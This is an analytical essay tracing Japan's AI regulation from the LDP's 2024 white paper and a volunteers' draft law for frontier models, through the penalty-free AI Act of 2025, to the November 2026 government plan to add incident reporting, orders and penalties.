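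The LDP's 2024 white paper, dated 11 April, is subtitled "Towards the world's most AI-friendly country". Its chapter on safety makes voluntary action under the guidelines the basis of Japanese policy, and also recommends that the government set up a "minimum necessary legal framework" for extremely high-risk AI models, drawing on the thinking in the volunteers' draft. The government was to decide which models and duties the framework should cover after studying developments abroad and the discussions in the Hiroshima AI Process. It was also to consider whether to revise existing laws on medicine, finance and self-driving vehicles, because a malfunction in these fields could do great harm.

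The team argued that rules and innovation need not conflict, since people use and develop AI more readily in an environment they trust. This is plausible for buyers. A hospital, for example, may adopt an AI system sooner if someone was required to test it. It is less clear whether the same rules would encourage developers to set up in Japan, and the team offered no evidence on that.

The party adopted the drafters' general idea but left most of the specific provisions in an annex, which reprints their one-page summary. The recommendations themselves contain none of the seven duties and no inspections or penalties. The drafters had wanted to select developers by scale or purpose, which officials could at least try to measure, but the party referred to "extremely high risk" without giving a test for it.

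The demand also varies in strength within the paper. In the opening chapter, the team writes that Japan needs to *consider* minimal legislation. In the governance chapter, it calls minimal legal duties on safety and transparency necessary, and in the formal recommendation it tells the government to create the framework. A ministry that preferred to wait could quote the opening chapter. The recommendation also omits the 2024 deadline that Nikkei had reported, although the same chapter gives the government until the summer to put together measures against disinformation.

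### Hirai's own words

Hirai headed the body that issued the recommendation, so he presumably accepted it. But he is not known to have called for binding rules on AI himself, though he may have discussed them in parliament or in an interview.

Hirai's closest thing to a personal statement that spring is his signed foreword to *デジタル・ニッポン 2024*, the LDP digital headquarters' general strategy, published on 21 May. In it he proposes a *deji-dō*, or "digital way". Japan had fallen to 32nd in a world ranking of digital competitiveness, which Hirai treats as an opportunity to learn from other countries' mistakes. He compares those countries to runners who set off too fast and tire, and wants Japan to go digital at a steadier pace without leaving anyone behind. He mentions generative AI in only one sentence, where he writes that Japan is steadily preparing the environment for it and web3. He doesn't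 mention the draft law or the developers of frontier models.

The strategy that follows the foreword includes a summary of the AI white paper. The strategy's own discussion of regulation, in a chapter on the use of data, calls on the government to manage risks without making innovative companies hold back. The document contains both positions, so Hirai's name at the front doesn't show how far he personally wanted to go. Taira is more directly connected to the draft law, because his team heard the presentation and he posted the slides on his own website.

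## From the 2024 proposal to the AI Act and planned penalties

Kishida's government took up the question of legislation about six weeks after the party's second white paper. On 22 May 2024 the AI Strategy Council discussed *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), a paper by Murai's officials in the AI Strategy Team. Like the volunteers' draft law, the paper treated developers of high-impact, high-risk AI, such as large foundation models, as a separate group. The officials thought the government should consider whether these developers needed a law on top of the guidelines, partly because a model's risks are hard to deal with once it is in wide use. They wanted no regulation for developers of low-risk AI, many of whom are start-ups or researchers.

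The officials also favored co-regulation, in which a law could set out the basics of managing risk and providing information, and bodies such as AISI could work out the details with industry. They suggested that if a foreign developer ignored the rules, the government might need measures aimed at those who supply or use its AI in Japan, a power the February draft law lacked.

This doesn't prove that the officials took their ideas from the draft. They had begun surveying foreign rules in November 2023, three months before the volunteers presented their slides, and both groups were looking at the same European and American examples. The officials were also more tentative, noting the burden on companies and the difficulty of enforcing rules online.

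The council supported the paper without dissent, according to its minutes, AI戦略会議 (2024). One member expected some criticism, but thought much of it would come from people talking past each other, and wanted a clearer idea of what "high risk" meant. Another said companies shouldn't have to operate in a legal grey area. The minutes don't name the speakers. Okada, a co-author of the draft law, attended, and Sanae Takaichi, then the minister for science and technology policy, opened the meeting. She was prime minister by the time the government moved towards penalties in 2026.

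### Why the government chose a lighter law

The study group on AI legislation first met in August 2024, with Matsuo as chair and Akiko Murakami of AISI as his deputy. AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025) lists Keiji Tonomura and Naoto Ikegai, two more of the draft's authors, among the members. Other members came from Fujitsu, the business federation Keidanren, software and AI industry associations, and an association of consumer advisers. The drafters therefore had a say in the group but were a small minority of its members.

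On 26 December 2024 the council and the study group agreed on an interim report, and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, Kishida's successor, told his government to submit a bill soon, as Jiji Press (2024) reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備*. A public consultation over the new year received 4,557 comments, including 340 from companies and other organisations, according to the group's secretariat. The two bodies adopted the final text, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), on 4 February.

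The report recommended a much less strict law than the volunteers had in mind. It proposed regulating by statute only what companies could not be expected to deal with voluntarily.

One was that existing laws already covered most of the risks. The members matched more than a dozen risks with the laws that apply to them and cited real cases, including one of someone using generative AI to write a computer virus, an offence under the Penal Code. They could name no applicable law for one risk, that humans might lose control of artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a person.

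Another reason was that Japanese companies have a reputation for being very careful to obey the law. New rules might lead them to hold back from research and new services more than the rules required, making Japan less competitive. The members offered no evidence for this worry, which is fair for domestic companies but is a poor argument against rules for frontier developers, which were mostly foreign. The same report notes that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan and recommends that any system cover them too.

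The members also pointed out that the state has to define precisely what it punishes, which takes time. A law without penalties could still influence companies by stating what they were supposed to do. The members doubted that a threshold based on computing power would catch every capable model.

On 20 January 2025, during the consultation, the new US administration revoked the 2023 executive order, which the drafters had used as evidence that the United States was moving towards hard law. This made it harder to argue that Japan was out of step with both Europe and America. The report mentions the revocation but does not give it as a reason for caution.

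The members did agree with the drafters that the government needed to know what AI companies were doing and could not find out without the companies' help. They therefore wanted a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for information. They also advised the government to keep studying whether future risks would call for further measures.

### The AI Act of 2025

Parliament passed the AI Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. Most of the Act concerns the government. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every minister, and it requires a basic plan for AI, according to the Cabinet Office's overview. The Act thus gave a legal basis to both the leadership body and the new national strategy that the party's team had asked for in 2023.

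The Act places few demands on companies. Under Article 7, those that use AI in their business must cooperate with national and local government policy. *グローバルビジネスと人権* (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026) describes this as in effect the only article addressed to companies. Article 16 requires the state to gather information on AI, analyse cases in which its improper use has violated people's rights, and respond with guidance, advice or other necessary measures. None of the Act's 28 articles contains a penalty.

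| | 2024 draft law | AI Act of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Control the risks of frontier models | Promote AI while dealing with its risks |
| Companies covered | Developers that the state designates by scale or purpose | Any company that uses AI in its business |
| Duties | Seven, including safety tests and security for model weights | Cooperate with government policy |
| Regular reports | To the government or a body such as AISI | None |
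| Investigation | Officials can demand information and inspect premises | Officials can ask, but cannot punish a refusal |
| Follow-up | Published assessments, calls for corrections, orders | Guidance, advice and information |
| Detailed standards | Written by industry | Government guidelines based on international norms |
| Penalties | Fines and criminal punishment | None |

In the earlier example of a developer that skips its safety tests and hides a break-in at a hospital, the Act would have changed fairly little. Officials who heard about the break-in could investigate it and give the developer advice, but if the developer refused to answer, they would have no legal way to compel it.

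A supplementary article of the Act requires the government to review how the law is working as international and social conditions change, and to take measures if necessary.

A new expert panel under the headquarters took over the council's work and first met on 19 September 2025. Matsuo was again chair, and the minutes list all eight members of the old council as members of the new panel. The eight others present included Ikegai, Murakami and Ren Ito, a co-founder of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, who had briefed the party's team in 2023.

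The AI Guidelines for Business continued alongside the Act. The two ministries issued version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, both voluntary. The Act changed the guidelines' position mainly by providing for separate state guidelines on the proper use and development of AI, which the headquarters adopted in December 2025. One Asia Lawyers Group warned companies not to treat the lack of penalties as permission to do nothing, since the two sets of guidelines fill gaps in the Act. In August 2026 an expert group began to revise the list of risks in the business guidelines, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026).

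### What the party asked for next

In December 2025 the LDP asked the government to strengthen AISI, as it had in April 2024. Its next major statement was the AI White Paper 2.0 of 19 May 2026, from the digital headquarters' subcommittee on AI and web3. The Japanese text, 自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), calls for Japan to become an "AI-driven state" and names three changes in thinking that this requires, one of which is a shift from "the strength of regulation" to "the design of trust".

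The phrase continues the 2024 white paper's argument about trust but leaves open whether rules should be binding. A government could build trust through either compulsory incident reports or voluntary certificates.

It is unclear whether Hirai headed the digital headquarters when the subcommittee finished this paper. He was leading the renamed body by October 2026, when he made his remarks on AI-enabled attacks.

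### From advice to orders

The government adopted its first basic plan under the Act in December 2025 and was revising it about six months later. The draft revision highlighted the growing risk of cyberattacks that exploit AI, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The cabinet approved the new plan on 14 July 2026. In it, the government promised to review the AI Act and related rules actively and continually.

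A working group under the expert panel began that review on 28 October. Three of its seven members, Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, had written the 2024 draft law. Akihisa Shiozaki, formerly executive director of the party's AI team and now a state minister at the Cabinet Office, opened the first meeting. According to the news site 日本時事新聞, he told the members that a one-dimensional debate about tightening or loosening regulation was no longer enough. This is close to the White Paper's position on trust, though Shiozaki may have been describing a widely held view.

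The members found fault with Article 16. One said it worked only in some respects, and that Japan might have reached the stage where the law should require companies to disclose certain information. Another pointed out that the article assumes someone's rights have already been violated, and doubted that officials could use it to demand a report when harm was merely likely. Others urged restraint. They didn't want an AI law to cover every risk involving AI, and they worried that Japanese companies would bear the whole burden if the state could not enforce its rules abroad.

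The group then heard from six companies on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese arm said voluntary efforts by developers were not enough and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. Google asked the government to avoid duties that apply before a company releases a model, and wanted incident reports only for cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked for limits on what companies had to hand over and for rules that worked equally well on foreign services. One of the main objections to binding rules in 2024 had been that they would put off foreign AI companies, but Anthropic, one of the most important of those companies, was now asking for them.

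By 18 November the officials had a fuller draft. They kept the policy of promoting AI and thought it wrong to regulate its development and use as such. New duties would apply only to services built on AI that could play a central part in serious harm, namely cyberattacks, major disruption from an AI system behaving unexpectedly, and terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons. Foreign services would be covered if enough people used them in Japan. Officials would consider exempting specialised AI with little potential for harm, and were wary of placing the same duties on a company that merely built someone else's model into its product.

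According to 日本時事新聞, the officials also disclosed that some companies, which they did not name, had refused to cooperate with surveys under Article 16. This is the most direct evidence that the Act had failed at something it was supposed to do, because the study group had wanted a law so that the government could get information from companies.

### The outline of 27 November 2026

On 27 November the government's panel outlined a bill to amend the Act. Providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, a requirement apparently aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). They would also have to report serious AI-related incidents to the government. Officials could make recommendations, then issue orders, and punish companies that disobeyed the orders, according to a fuller version of the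 story, Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). The government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament.

The news agency Kyodo, as summarised by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), put more emphasis on the risk of humans losing control of AI. The two accounts are compatible because the draft of 18 November covered both dangers. Loss of control was also the only risk for which the study group had found no existing law in 2025.

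*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year and on-site inspections. These details need confirmation, because Jiji's report mentions no amounts, prison terms or inspections, and the draft of 18 November left the penalties open. The reported maximum fine would be small for a company the size of Google. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models.

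Like the volunteers' slides of February 2024, the outline singles out the most capable AI, covers foreign companies and would give the state power to demand information and issue orders. The officials' draft of 18 November would also expand the role of AISI, which the volunteers had thought developers might report to. The draft adopted the narrower of the slides' two versions of the penalties, which would not punish neglecting safety in itself.

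The volunteers' proposal and the November draft differ mostly in a company's day-to-day duties. The volunteers listed seven duties, whereas the November draft has one general duty to take safety measures. The volunteers wanted developers to report regularly on their compliance, while the officials proposed reports when serious harm occurs or when the state asks for one. On this point the officials were closer to Google than to Anthropic. The volunteers also planned for industry to write the detailed standards, while the November draft leaves much of the detail for later, including the performance level at which the duties begin.

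In the hospital example, the 2026 outline would improve on the 2024 draft in one respect, because the developer would have a specific duty to report the break-in if it counted as a serious incident. Whether it would count is very uncertain until the government defines the term and sets a deadline. Officials would probably discover the missing safety tests only afterwards, when they began asking questions.

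Three of the 2024 draft's five authors are in the seven-member group, but it is unclear whether the outline was based on their draft. The published summary of the group's first meeting leaves out the speakers' names, so outsiders can't tell what the three contributed. The sequence of recommendation, order and penalty is also common in Japanese regulatory law, and any competent official could have proposed it.

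The timing suggests that AI-enabled cyberattacks prompted the planned penalties. The government chose a law without penalties in 2025 and reconsidered only after such attacks became a serious concern in 2026. The officials gave that concern as a reason for legislating, along with new duties on developers in California and the EU. The contents of the November draft are also consistent with this explanation. Its five items leave out telling users when a service uses generative AI and promoting research on risks to society, which were on the volunteers' list but would not stop an attack.

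The attacks gave the government its reason to reopen the law, but the refusals under Article 16 explain why it wanted powers to demand information as well as better defences. The volunteers had warned in 2024 that officials would lack information about developers, and by November 2026 some companies had refused to answer officials' questions. According to a Kyodo report relayed by IT之家, officials wanted the power to act against malicious companies that refused to talk to them. The government's plan was close to the enforcement half of the 2024 draft.
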